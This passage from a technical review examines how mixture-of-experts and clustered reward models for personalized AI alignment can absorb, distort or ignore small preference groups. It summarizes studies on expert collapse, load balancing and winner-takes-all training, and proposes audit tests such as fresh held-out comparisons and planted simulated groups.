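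Barreto and colleagues also tried in-context adaptation, in which a language model predicts a person's next choice from earlier choices included in its prompt, without further training. With ten examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. The people were also simulated, and their arbitrary combinations of tastes, which could include a liking for adverbs, may be harder for a language model to predict than the tastes of real people.

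A more realistic test used existing reward models in place of people. The researchers trained on all but one of them and adapted to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. Their method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. But each of these reward models reflects the average preferences of many people, so none is as unusual as an individual can be.

Their theory recommends recruiting many people rather than collecting many comparisons from each. For $m$ people with $n$ comparisons each, the gap between a model's loss in training and its loss on new people is at most roughly proportional to

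$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{within}}/n+V_{\text{between}}}{m}}$$

where the two $V$ terms measure how much the loss varies within and between people. If they are equal and the budget is 10,000 comparisons, asking 400 people 25 questions each makes this quantity 3.6 times as large as asking 10,000 people one question each. This seems to contradict the condition that two groups need three comparisons per person. But the formula describes how well the training loss predicts the loss on new people, while the condition concerns whether the data can reveal the groups at all. Developers need many people to include rare preferences and several comparisons from each person to recognize them.

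| Method | What happens to someone who fits badly | Test on types absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO (Chidambaram and colleagues) | Shared among the existing sub-models | None |
| Mallows model with new clusters (Zuccato and colleagues) | May open a new cluster | None |
| Reward features (Barreto and colleagues) | Gets individual weights on known features | Simulated people and held-out reward models |
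| Examples in the prompt (Barreto and colleagues) | The language model tries to infer their taste | The same simulated people |
| Sign estimator (*The Sign Estimator*) | Counts toward the average | None |

Even the test of reward features on new people covered only new combinations of the same 13 properties. None of the 500 people cared about a property outside that set. If a person's main concern is missing from the learned features, no choice of weights can add it.

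A model may still predict a person's choices well when it misses something they value. Suppose a person cares equally about two unrelated things, such as brevity and whether the chatbot admits uncertainty, and the model has a feature only for brevity. In half of all comparisons, both favor the same response, and the model is right. In the other half they conflict, and the model is right only when brevity matters more, which is half the time. Its overall accuracy is 75%, higher than in the test with 500 simulated people.

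## What do mixture-of-experts studies show?

Researchers have studied mixture-of-experts models much more than best-fit routing. These models also divide data among several sub-models, called experts, and a small network called a router decides how much each expert contributes to a given input. Many large language models use this design to save computation, because only a few experts have to run for each word. Most routers use only the input, while best-fit routing also uses the person's recorded choice.

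### Routing with and without the answer

Suppose a router gives two experts equal weight on a prompt. Expert 1 predicts that a person will prefer response A with probability 0.9, and expert 2 predicts it with probability 0.3. The person picks A. Mixture-of-experts reward models handle this comparison in one of two ways.

The simpler method averages the experts' scores and checks the average against the person's choice. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for human judgments of robot movements. Both experts receive the same correction, scaled by their weights, so each gets half of the comparison whichever response the person picks.

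The alternative, used by Shen and colleagues and by Bohne and colleagues, is to train on the mixture likelihood. Expert 1 then gets 75% of the training weight for the comparison if the person picks A, but 12.5% if the person picks B. These methods are therefore soft versions of best-fit routing, even though their routers use only the input.

Averaging scores avoids selecting data by which response people chose. If 70% of people prefer A on some prompt, both experts learn from data in which 70% of the choices are A, so neither learns that everyone prefers A or that everyone prefers B. But, like MiCRo's router, this design can't separate people who disagree about the same prompt. The average is still one score per response, so the theorem by Shen and colleagues about a single Bradley–Terry model applies to it however many experts contribute.

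What carries over to best-fit routing from both designs is the competition between sub-models for data.

### How one expert takes over

An expert with a small early lead can end up with nearly all the data:

1. The experts start with random differences, and one happens to have a slightly lower loss on most inputs.
2. The router learns to give this expert more weight, say 60% instead of 50%.
3. An expert's updates are proportional to its weight, so for the same error the leader now learns 1.5 times as fast as its rival.
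4. The leader improves faster, and the router raises its weight again. At 90%, it learns nine times as fast.
5. If the model runs only the highest-weighted experts, an expert that drops below the cutoff on an input learns nothing from it.

Researchers call the result expert collapse. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, worked out how long a neglected expert needs to recover after it has become the better choice. With two experts, let $p$ be the neglected expert's weight and $\Delta$ its advantage over the other. Under continuous gradient descent on the router,

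$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2\,p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta$$

The weight appears squared because a small weight slows recovery in two ways. The loss barely depends on an expert with little weight, so the router gets only a weak signal to change that expert's raw score. Any change in the raw score also has little effect on the weight.

If $\Delta$ stays at 1, an expert takes 6.6 units of time to go from a weight of 10% to 50%. Starting from 1%, it takes 54 units, and from 0.1%, it takes 506. Training may well end before an expert with a very low weight recovers.

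With more than two experts, recovery can be much faster. If the experts with the most weight tend to be worse, the router moves weight away from them, and the neglected expert receives some of it even if it is no better than the average. The recovery time then grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$.

Xu and colleagues also prove that collapse is temporary in a simplified model where the experts keep learning. Every expert's weight settles above zero, though possibly very close to it. But in that model all the experts are trained on the same target, so the error eventually disappears and the router stops shifting weight. When people disagree about the same prompt, some error always remains, and the proof does not cover that case.

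They also trained a small language model with eight experts per layer on news text. When they made the router's training signal the same for a neglected expert and a competing one on one class of text, the neglected expert took longer to recover. This suggests that recovery depends on inputs where the expert is recognizably better. If an expert suits 5% of people and the router cannot tell their prompts from anyone else's, the expert looks worse than the other experts on average, and the router cannot identify the prompts where it is better.

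### What load balancing does to a group of 5%

Developers usually prevent collapse with load balancing, a penalty on uneven use of the experts. Yuan and colleagues add this term to the loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\bar g_k-\frac1K\Big)^2$$

Here $\bar g_k$ is expert $k$'s average weight over a batch of data. Yuan and colleagues used four experts and $\lambda=0.01$. Without the penalty, their router collapsed to one expert within the first 1,000 of 10,000 training rounds.

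Suppose that a group makes up 5% of the data, that the router can recognize its inputs, and that one of the four experts serves only this group. The other three share the remaining 95%, or 31.7% each. The sum in the formula is

$$(0.05-0.25)^2+3\,(0.317-0.25)^2\approx 0.053$$

If the group stays with one expert, the penalty falls to zero only if that expert takes on another 20% of the data, so four fifths of its training data comes from outsiders. If group members choose A with probability 0.3 and everyone else chooses it with probability 0.7, the expert learns a rate of 0.62 and wrongly predicts that the group prefers A. Spreading the group evenly over all four experts also brings the penalty to zero. The penalty keeps every expert in use, but it doesn't measure whether any of them represents the group.

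How much this matters depends on $\lambda$. At 0.01, the dedicated expert adds 0.0005 to the average loss, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the group's own average loss by more than 0.011. Almost any real difference in preferences would be enough. At $\lambda=0.5$, the required improvement would be 0.53, about three quarters of the loss from guessing. Yuan and colleagues' penalty is therefore probably too weak to force the group to share an expert, although a stronger one would.

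Shen and colleagues use a different penalty, which pulls the weights toward $1/K$ on each prompt instead of on average. With their strength of 0.5 and four experts, sending a prompt entirely to one expert adds $0.5\ln 4\approx 0.69$ more to the penalty than dividing it equally. That is as much as the whole loss from guessing, so decisive routing would rarely lower the total loss.

Equal totals also don't show much about how individual inputs are split among experts. Xu and colleagues point out that each input can go almost entirely to one expert while all the experts receive the same amount of data overall.

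### Four preference studies

In **MiCRo**, Shen and colleagues trained several small reward models on top of a frozen larger one. They used HelpSteer2 and RPR, a dataset in which the better response depends on a stated criterion such as clarity or humor. They describe both datasets as human-labeled, but they made the comparisons from ratings of separate qualities. The "groups" in their tests are therefore qualities of a response rather than kinds of people.

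When the researchers picked the best expert for each quality, average accuracy was 92.1% on RPR and 81.1% on HelpSteer2. When a router trained on 50 examples per quality chose how to weight the experts, accuracy was 82.2% and 78.3%. A single reward model scored 65.9% and 76.3%. The router was about ten points less accurate on RPR than the best experts. It was also less accurate than the single model on five of the 14 qualities, including creativity and storytelling.

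The test prompts stated which quality the user wanted. In another test on RPR, with models trained on a much larger general dataset, MiCRo scored 81.1% and a single reward model scored 80.0%. Separate experts may add little when the prompt already states which quality the user wants.

In **Mix- and MoE-DPO**, Bohne and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews that were positive, informative and grammatical. They constructed the preferences, using one of three scoring rules for each comparison. The mixture scored higher than a single DPO model on sentiment (0.654 versus 0.610) and grammar (0.241 versus 0.216), but lower on informativeness (0.326 versus 0.363).

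The three experts' average shares of the comparisons that matched their own scoring rules were 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, close to an even split. The researchers nevertheless interpret the experts' shares of the data as a sign of specialization.

The second experiment used two tasks, film reviews and book reviews, with 25,000 comparisons each. The sentiment score rose from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. The gate started from a classifier that identified the right task only about 65% of the time, and training it further helped mainly on books. Because the tasks were the same size, the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a small one.

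Yuan and colleagues tested PrefMoE using comparisons from real annotators, 100 for simulated walking and maze tasks and ten for robot-arm tasks. They trained robots on the resulting rewards and measured how well they performed. The main baseline, PrefMMT, is the same model with a single expert.

| Tasks | Single-score model without sequence context | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 60.7 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
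| Mazes | 25.6 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm | 62.7 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

For one of the two mazes, the paper's text ranks PrefMMT first, while its results table puts PrefMoE ahead.

PrefMoE's lead over PrefMMT on the walking tasks was negligible with ten annotators and large with 100, although the number of comparisons stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the experts capture different kinds of preference. The experts could plausibly capture preferences that vary with the movement, but not differences between annotators, because the model gives every annotator the same score for the same movement. Four experts also have more parameters than one, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the extra parameters from the effect of specialization.

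Each additional 10% of labels reversed at random lowered PrefMoE's performance by about 3.4 points and PrefMMT's by 6.8. PrefMoE's greater robustness may be bad for minorities, for the same reason that loss filters are.

**Sparse reward experts.** In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) examined what such experts learn. They trained models with five experts on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which covers academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions. Their sparse model adds three terms to the loss to encourage sending each prompt to few experts, using all experts equally overall, and keeping the experts' judgments uncorrelated.

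| Model | Accuracy | Evenness of weights on each prompt | Purity | Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 70.7% | | | |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 72.9% | 0.996 | 60.8% | −0.4 points |
| MiCRo | 72.6% | 1.000 | 50.3% | 0.2 points |
| Sparse mixture of experts | 70.2% | 0.157 | 84.8% | 5.6 points |

An evenness of 1 means every expert gets the same weight. Purity is the share of an expert's 50 highest-weighted prompts that belong to its main topic. Specialization is how much better the expert does on that topic than the average expert.

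In the two conventional models, the router weighted the experts almost equally. MiCRo's penalty encourages even weighting, but it can't be the only cause, because the ordinary mixture routed almost as evenly without it. A developer can therefore train five experts and see accuracy rise by two points, even though no expert represents a distinct set of preferences.

The sparse model separated all four topics but was slightly less accurate than a single reward model. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy mainly to the academic and professional questions, where the router often didn't give the most weight to the strongest expert.

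Specialization helped when they adapted the models to new criteria. They trained sparse and conventional mixture models with 20 experts on a larger dataset, then kept the experts fixed and adjusted only the router, using 50 examples for each of seven RPR criteria. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1% for the sparse model, compared with gains of 9.6 points for the conventional mixture and 9.4 for MiCRo. The gains were largest for criteria that the original model predicted badly, such as humor. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark of simulated users, the sparse model gained only 2.5 points, while the other two got slightly worse.

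None of the four studies reports results for a small group of people.

| Study | Preferences | Finest breakdown of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Ratings of separate qualities | By quality |
| Bohne and colleagues | Constructed scoring rules | By scoring rule, or by two equal-sized tasks |
| Yuan and colleagues | Human judgments of robot movements | By robot task |
| Wang and colleagues | Human choices, stated criteria, simulated users | By topic or criterion |

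### When the right expert exists but the router does not choose it

The difficulty with academic questions that Wang and colleagues reported also appears in large language models. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested whether routers choose experts well. Their main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, runs eight of 128 experts for each token, which is a word or part of a word. They took correct solutions to hard math problems and, at each token, compared the router's choice with 32 other sets of eight experts. They scored each set by the probability it gave to the next token in the solution.

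The choice of experts hardly mattered on easy tokens. But on the 7% of tokens where the alternatives gave the right token an average probability of 50% or less, the router's set was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, while a random pick would have been best 3% of the time. The router's set gave the right token an average probability of 40.2%, compared with 60.6% for the best set. Three other language models showed the same pattern.

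Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which covers only the experts that ran and so gives the router no information about whether others would have done better. Load balancing doesn't help because it contains no information about which experts suit a particular token.

Best-fit routing avoids this problem during training because every sub-model scores every record, but it uses the answer to choose among them. The same selection affects Yoon and colleagues' measurement, because they picked the best of 33 sets after seeing the right token. Even if the sets' probabilities varied only by chance, the best of 33 would be about two standard deviations above the average. The 20-point gap is therefore an upper limit on what a better router could gain, and probably a generous one.

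Their follow-up experiment supports the same conclusion. They retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to favor sets of experts that had given the right token a higher probability. The model then solved slightly more competition problems when it had several attempts. On the hard tokens, the router picked the best set about 2% of the time, up from 0.6%, but the gap between its set and the best one did not shrink.

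Yoon and colleagues studied math, where the right answer doesn't depend on the person, so their numbers don't transfer to preferences.

### More experts in use, but no better accuracy

If collapse is harmful, preventing it should improve results. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026) tested this on emotion recognition from speech, text and body movement and found no clear improvement. They compared two versions of a seven-expert model, both without load balancing. In the second version, the three kinds of data influenced one another before reaching the router.

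The effective number of experts is 1 if one expert gets all the weight and 7 if all get the same. It rose from 1.88 in the first version to 3.25 in the second, and the router began to send different emotions to different experts. Accuracy was 66.5% in the first version and 67.8% in the second. Across six runs of each version, that difference was well within chance ($p=0.646$), and the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 7.3. Routing data were available for three runs of the first version, and the run with the lowest effective number of experts was also the most accurate of the three.

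Hussamuddin and Fayyaz suggest that the experts had not learned different things, so the router's choice among them made little difference. The study used only 3,838 training examples, and more data might change the result. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a balanced router as evidence that a reward model represents more kinds of preference. Wang and colleagues' conventional models are a more extreme case, since they used all five experts equally but the experts barely specialized.

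### Winner-takes-all training

The closest relative of best-fit routing is winner-takes-all training, which researchers developed for tasks with several possible answers. The model makes $K$ predictions for each input, and only the prediction closest to the observed answer learns from it. Letzelter, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators*, describe where this leads. If the loss is squared distance, each predictor settles at the average of the answers it wins:

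$$f_k(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid Y\text{ is closest to } f_k(x)\,\big]$$

Like hard assignment, this selects by outcome, and it splits a single bell-shaped population in two, as in the earlier example about taste for detail.

*COMPOTE* (Castres Saint Martin, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2026) applies winner-takes-all training to human choices. Its model predicts which of about 25,000 Amazon products a customer will review next. The model has several heads, and each gives every product a probability. In pure winner-takes-all training, only whichever head gave the highest probability to the product actually reviewed learns from that example. This is best-fit routing of single choices with hard assignment, though the choices are among products.

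Collapse is worse here than with a softmax router, because a head that never wins gets no updates and stays as it is. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, a neglected expert always keeps at least a little weight and can recover slowly. Some researchers update the best few heads instead of one, or pass a small part of each update to all of them, much as Kim and colleagues do with their weight $\nu$.

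Castres Saint Martin and colleagues start with nearly equal updates and gradually make the competition stricter. If head $m$ gives the chosen product the probability $p_m$, its share of the update is

$$\gamma_m=\frac{p_m^{1/\tau}}{\sum_l p_l^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose one head gives the product a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.2. The first head gets 53% of the update at $\tau=10$, 75% at $\tau=1$, which is ordinary soft assignment with equal priors, and almost all of it at $\tau=0.1$. During training $\tau$ falls toward zero, so all the heads get a chance to learn, but the procedure still ends in hard assignment.

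The model recommended products more accurately than the baselines on three datasets, and tests with models of the same size suggest that the training schedule caused the improvement. The scores are averages over customers, though, and don't show who benefited. Castres Saint Martin and colleagues describe a failure they call saturation, and recommend against using too many heads because of it. If two products are both popular, one head may predict the first with certainty and another head the second, so the predictions no longer reflect which is more popular. The same thing happened in the earlier example where 70% of choices were A and 30% were B.

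### Do small groups get more than their share of predictors?

The theory of winner-takes-all training offers an argument that small groups should do well. Letzelter and colleagues use a theorem by Paul Zador about the best way to represent a distribution with a large number of points. Placing another predictor where many already are brings little improvement, so the best arrangement puts relatively more of them in sparse regions. If answers have $d$ dimensions and density $\rho$, the density of predictors is proportional to

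$$\rho^{\,d/(d+2)}$$

The exponent is below 1, which favors regions with few people. Suppose that 5% of people belong to one group and 95% to another, and that opinions within each group are equally spread out. The small group's share of the predictors is then:

| Dimensions | Small group's share of predictors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 10 | 7.9% |
| 100 | 5.3% |

The advantage is large in one dimension and nearly gone in 100. Preferences between chatbot responses probably vary in many ways, so a developer shouldn't expect much advantage. The theorem also describes the best arrangement of very many predictors. With only four, 7.9% is about a third of a predictor, and training may not find the best arrangement.

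The number of predictors near a group also depends on how widely its members' opinions vary. In one of Letzelter and colleagues' simulations, a single predictor out of 20 covered a tight cluster that contained up to 45% of the data. That is sensible, because one predictor is enough for people who agree, but it makes the number of predictors near a group a poor guide to the group's size.

The more serious problem is that the theorem assumes squared distance, whereas best-fit routing uses likelihood. Castres Saint Martin and colleagues prove that with likelihood, the best heads divide the choices as evenly as possible. Kearns and colleagues traced this bias toward equal sizes to the term $H(w)$, and nothing offsets it if each head can perfectly match the data it receives. With four heads, each should receive 25% of the choices, so a group that makes 5% of the choices has to share a head with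 others.

Real reward models are less flexible, so they fit worse when different groups are combined. In the formula by Kearns and colleagues, giving a 5% group its own sub-model instead of splitting the data into four equal shares lowers $H(w)$ from 1.386 to 1.242. To offset this drop, the sub-models must fit their data better by at least 0.144 per record on average, or by 2.9 per record in the group if nobody else benefits. When the method routes whole people, the improvement adds up over all of each person's comparisons. A separate sub-model for the group would then require an improvement of roughly 0.29 per comparison if each member makes ten comparisons, but only 0.029 if each makes 100.

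## How can one tell whether values are being lost?

Developers usually check average loss and overall accuracy, but a small group has little effect on either. Suppose a group makes up 2% of people, and its sub-model predicts its choices correctly 20% of the time instead of 80%. Overall accuracy falls by only 1.2 points. On a test set of 2,000 comparisons, accuracy typically varies by about one point through chance alone, so a developer could easily miss the drop.

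Both figures are even less informative if the developer picks the best sub-model for each record after seeing the choice. In *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning*, Letzelter, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) trained a winner-takes-all model with five predictors to locate sounds. On recordings with one sound at a time, the best of the five predictions was off by 3.6 degrees on average, but the error was 48 degrees when all five counted equally. A model with one predictor had an error of 4.0 degrees by either measure.

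An audit therefore needs comparisons that were not used for routing or training. The developer can set aside 30% of each person's comparisons at random, then score them with the sub-model the finished system would use for that person.

Some of these comparisons should use shared prompts, assigned at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that when people write their own prompts, their preferences may correlate with what they ask. Medical experts, for example, may ask more specialized questions and also prefer more technical answers. A high loss for one person could then reflect harder prompts rather than a poorly fitting sub-model.

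### Fit for each person, especially the worst served

For person $i$, routed to sub-model $k(i)$, the average loss on $m_i$ fresh comparisons is

$$\bar\ell_i=-\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j}\log P_{k(i)}(\text{choice } j)$$

For each person, the developer subtracts a pooled model's loss from the routed model's loss on the same comparisons. A positive difference means routing made predictions for that person worse. The average differences for the worst-served 1%, 5% and 10% of people are the most useful, because they can reveal people whom the method has absorbed or ignored.

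With few comparisons per person, however, some people will by chance look badly served. Suppose that a model correctly gives everyone an 80% chance of making the choice it favors. With ten fresh comparisons each, 12% of people would still have a loss above 0.69, the loss from guessing, and with 50 each, 1.4% would. Picking out the worst-served people by their choices also selects by outcome, so the developer should identify them with half of the fresh comparisons and measure their loss on the other half.

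A persistently high loss could still come from careless answers. To look for a shared preference, the developer can train an extra reward model on some of the worst-served people and test it on the others, using only comparisons that weren't used to select them. If it predicts the others' choices better than the pooled model does, these people probably have something in common that the sub-models missed.

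### The gap between old and fresh comparisons

In the earlier example of 90 majority and 10 minority members, the minority sub-model fit the choices used for routing better than it fit new choices from the same people. The table gives the losses for both sub-models when each person makes five comparisons.

| Routing method | Sub-model | Loss on comparisons used for routing | Loss on fresh comparisons |
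|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | Minority | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| | Majority | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| | Both | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Weighted by group size | Minority | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| | Majority | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| | Both | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| None (pooled model) | | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Both versions of routing beat the pooled model on the old comparisons but do worse on fresh ones. With weighting, the overall gap is only 0.06, but the gap for the minority sub-model is 0.49, so the developer should calculate the gap separately for each sub-model.

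This test mainly detects distortion. Ordinary overfitting also produces a gap, especially in small clusters, so the developer should compare the observed gap with the gap for random clusters of the same size. A gap of zero doesn't rule out absorption, because a large sub-model can fit an absorbed group equally badly on old and fresh comparisons. Statisticians make a similar comparison in latent class analysis, which sorts people into classes by their answers to questions. Kroopnick, Chen and colleagues, in *Assessing Classification Bias in Latent Class Analysis*, compared classification success on the data used for fitting with success when one person at a time was left out.

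### A test for selection from econometrics

If a developer has an old dataset and can't collect or set aside fresh comparisons, a test modeled on Heckman's correction may help. The developer adds a term for selection to the sub-model and checks whether the term's coefficient is zero.

With hard assignment of people, the developer can calculate this term from the routing rule. For each comparison $j$ made by a member of cluster $k$, let

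$$s_j=\ln\frac{P(\text{person is routed to } k\mid \text{picks the first response})}{P(\text{person is routed to } k\mid \text{picks the second response})}$$

To estimate the two probabilities, the developer fixes choice $j$, simulates the person's other choices from sub-model $k$ many times, and counts how often the rule sends the person to $k$. If everyone in the cluster has the same preferences, with a true score gap of $\Delta r_j$, Bayes' rule gives

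$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first}\mid \text{routed to } k)}{P(\text{second}\mid \text{routed to } k)}=\Delta r_j+s_j$$

The developer then refits the sub-model's last layer with $\theta s_j$ added to the score gap, and tests whether $\theta=0$. Because choices made by the same person are correlated, the developer should estimate the standard error by resampling people, keeping each person's choices together.

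In the example with 90 and ten people, suppose likelihood alone routes a majority member to the majority cluster. Then $s_j$ is 0.34 in favor of A if that person made five comparisons, and 0.02 if they made 25. In the data used for routing, such people therefore choose A 77% of the time with five comparisons and 70% with 25, although their preference is the same. If all participants had made five comparisons on this one question, $s_j$ would be the same for everyone, and the regression couldn't separate it from a stronger liking for A.

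The test depends on several assumptions:

- The number of comparisons, or whatever else makes $s_j$ vary, is unrelated to what people prefer. Assigning the number at random ensures this. If people choose how many to make, enthusiasts may have different tastes.
- A person's choices are independent of one another once their preferences are known.
- The sub-model's form is right, and its probabilities are accurate enough to simulate the choices.
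- Everyone in the cluster belongs to one group. Small clusters are the most likely to violate this.

Failing to reject $\theta=0$ is weak evidence that the sub-model is unbiased. In theory, the coefficient is 1 when the assumptions hold and the same choices decide the routing, so the developer should check whether the confidence interval also includes 1. If it does, there are too few data to distinguish the two values. In the example, detecting the difference between 77% and 70% takes roughly 800 comparisons from each kind of person, but the minority cluster has only about 115 in total. If the interval includes 0 but not 1, one of the assumptions is probably wrong.

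Even a precise estimate near zero would not show that the cluster's members belong in it, or that every group has a sub-model. Where fresh comparisons exist, the gap in loss is easier to interpret because doing so doesn't require a model of selection.

### Do the assignments hold up?

**Split halves.** The developer splits each person's comparisons in half, routes the person with each half separately, and counts how often the two results agree. In the example, with five comparisons per half, routing by likelihood alone sends 73% of people to the same sub-model both times, only eight percentage points more than unrelated assignments with the same cluster sizes would. Of the people routed to the minority cluster with the first half, only 41% return to it with the second, compared with 82% for the majority cluster, which suggests that membership in the minority cluster is unreliable.

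The developer can train the system repeatedly from different random starting values, match up the clusters across runs, and check whether each small cluster reappears. *Chronic Diseases Self-Efficacy Profiles and Healthcare Utilisation Patterns Among Older Adults*, a latent profile study of 459 people in Albania, used up to 51 starts for each candidate model and refitted the chosen model to 100 resampled datasets. The sample could be used to describe broad patterns, but according to the study, even these checks can't guarantee stable estimates for very small groups.

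Stable assignments can still be wrong. Clustering can split a single bell-shaped population into the same two halves from different starting points, as in the earlier example of taste for detail. A method can also absorb the same minority into a larger group on every run.

The developer can measure the margin between sub-models by comparing the likelihoods of the best and second-best sub-models for each person, or by calculating the probability that the person belongs to the assigned cluster. *Profiling Experiences of Bullying in the Elementary School*, a latent class study, treats an average probability above 0.70 within a class as a sign of good separation. In the example with weighting by group size, the average is 0.95 for the majority cluster and 0.66 for the minority cluster. The average over everyone is 0.92, which would hide the minority cluster's low average.

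A narrow margin may mean that a person's preferences fall between those of two groups, that the person has made few comparisons, or that two sub-models are nearly identical. A wide margin does not prove a good fit, because with enough comparisons one bad sub-model can beat another decisively. People with a wide margin and a high loss on fresh comparisons are the first to examine, since they may belong to a group that has no sub-model.

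### Counting what each sub-model wins

To detect collapse, Letzelter and colleagues count how many validation examples each predictor wins and calculate the entropy of the counts. If sub-model $k$ wins a share $q_k$ of the records, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k$$

The entropy of the sub-models' wins is highest when all the sub-models win equally often and zero when one wins everything. One paper measures collapse as the negative of this entropy. It found no collapse in its own model with 20 predictors, because the wins were spread widely.

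Low entropy can indicate that some sub-models have stopped learning, which may leave some groups unrepresented. But high entropy does not show that small groups are well served. In the example, correctly dividing people into groups of 90 and 10 gives an entropy of 0.33. Routing by likelihood alone gives a higher entropy, 0.54, because it fills the minority cluster with majority members.

The developer also has to be careful with sub-models that rarely win. In another experiment, Letzelter and colleagues replaced about 2% of the training examples with outliers. Some predictors moved to cover the outliers, and the researchers suggest switching off predictors with very low scores when the model is in use. This makes sense for corrupted data, but a sub-model that wins 2% of preference data may represent a real group, and switching it off would ignore that group.

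### Planting a group with known preferences

The tests so far don't show what a real group prefers, so the developer can't be sure what the system lost. In a planted-group test, the developer adds simulated people with known preferences and checks whether the system finds them. The protocol below is for a system that routes people.

1. **Choose a preference.** Train a pooled reward model $r_0$ on the real data. Pick a property $f$ that is easy to detect, such as whether a response admits uncertainty, and set it to 1 if the response has the property and 0 if not. The planted people's reward is $r^*=r_0+\beta f$, with $\beta=2$ to begin with. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so they pick a response with the property 88% of the time if the two responses are otherwise equal.
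2. **Add the people.** For a planted share $\pi$ and $N$ real people, add $\pi N/(1-\pi)$ simulated ones. With 1,000 real people, shares of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% require 10, 53, 111 and 250. Give each one the prompts and pairs of responses of a randomly chosen real person, and replace only the choices. The system then can't recognize planted people by their prompts or their number of comparisons.
3. **Set aside test data.** Keep 30% of everyone's comparisons fresh. Also prepare a set $T$ of 1,000 pairs that nobody has judged, half of which differ in the planted property.
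4. **Run the whole system.** Include any filtering, load balancing and automatic choice of the number of sub-models, and don't adjust anything for the planted group. Do 20 runs for each share, with new simulated people and new starting values each time.
5. **Train two models for comparison.** One is a pooled model trained on all the data, including the planted people's. The other is trained on the planted people alone, as if the developer knew who they were.
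6. **Measure the error.** For each model $k$, compare the predicted probability of choosing the first response with the true one:

$$E_k=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big|P_k(t)-P^*(t)\big|$$

7. **Decide whether the system found the group.** Take the sub-model with the lowest error. The group counts as found if this error is at least halfway down from the pooled model's error to that of the model trained on planted people alone. If the latter is no better than the pooled model, the group has too little data for a separate model, and the run can't test the routing.
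8. **Record the results.** The share recovered is the proportion of planted people routed to that sub-model, or zero if the system didn't find the group. Also record the sub-model's error, the proportion of its members who are planted, and the proportion of planted comparisons that a filter dropped.
9. **Repeat with $\beta=0$.** These people have no distinctive preference. The share of them that still ends up in one sub-model shows how much apparent recovery comes from cluster sizes and chance.

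If few planted people reach the sub-model, the system has absorbed the others. If most reach it but its error is large, the sub-model has distorted their preference. The developer can measure the direction of the error by regressing the sub-model's score gaps on the true ones. A slope above 1 means the sub-model exaggerates the preference, and a slope below 1 means the sub-model dilutes it. If a filter dropped most of the planted comparisons, the system has ignored the group.

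The share recovered and the error can both look good even when most of the cluster's members are outsiders. The next table applies these measures to the simple example with two known groups, using likelihood alone and five comparisons per person. The minority's true rate of choosing A is 0.30.

| Minority share | Share recovered | Rate the sub-model learned | Minority members in its cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
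| 1% | 84% | 0.35 | 5% |
| 5% | 84% | 0.33 | 21% |
| 10% | 84% | 0.31 | 36% |
| 20% | 84% | 0.29 | 56% |

As before, the learned rate is close to the truth only because two errors offset each other, so only the last column shows the problem.

The developer should report how many of the 20 runs found the group, as well as the average share recovered. An average of 50% could mean that every run recovered half the group, or that half the runs recovered all of it.

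Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because planted people all follow one rule and are probably easier to find than a real group of the same size. If the system misses them, it will probably also miss real people with a similar but less uniform preference. A pass applies only to the preference tested, so the developer should repeat the test with other properties, smaller values of $\beta$ and fewer comparisons per person.

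### How well do similar methods find small classes?

Researchers have run many such tests on latent class analysis and related methods, using simulated questionnaire answers or simulated measurements instead of preferences between chatbot responses.

The most encouraging result for small groups comes from Padgett and Tipton (2020), in *Identifying latent classes with ordered categorical indicators*. In one setting, they simulated classes of 89%, 8% and 3%, with ten questions and five possible answers to each. With 500 people, the smallest class had about 15 members. To choose the number of classes, they tried several criteria, including the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

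$$\text{BIC}=-2\log L+p\ln n$$

where $L$ is the likelihood, $p$ the number of parameters and $n$ the sample size. The model with the lowest BIC had the correct three classes in 88% to 100% of usable runs. The bootstrap likelihood ratio test, which compares the improvement from adding a class with the improvement in data simulated without it, was right in 73% to 91%. An earlier simulation by Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén (2007), in *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis*, had found the bootstrap test very consistent and BIC the best of the information criteria.

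Padgett and Tipton's classes were unusually easy to tell apart because members gave their class's typical answer to each question 70% to 90% of the time, and the typical answers differed between classes. The researchers also excluded runs in which the fitting procedure failed to converge, which made up as many as 26% of runs in the settings with a 3% class. When they treated the five answers as points on a continuous scale, BIC picked the right number of classes in at most 11% of runs. They checked only the number of classes, so a correct result doesn't show that the model described the 3% class accurately.

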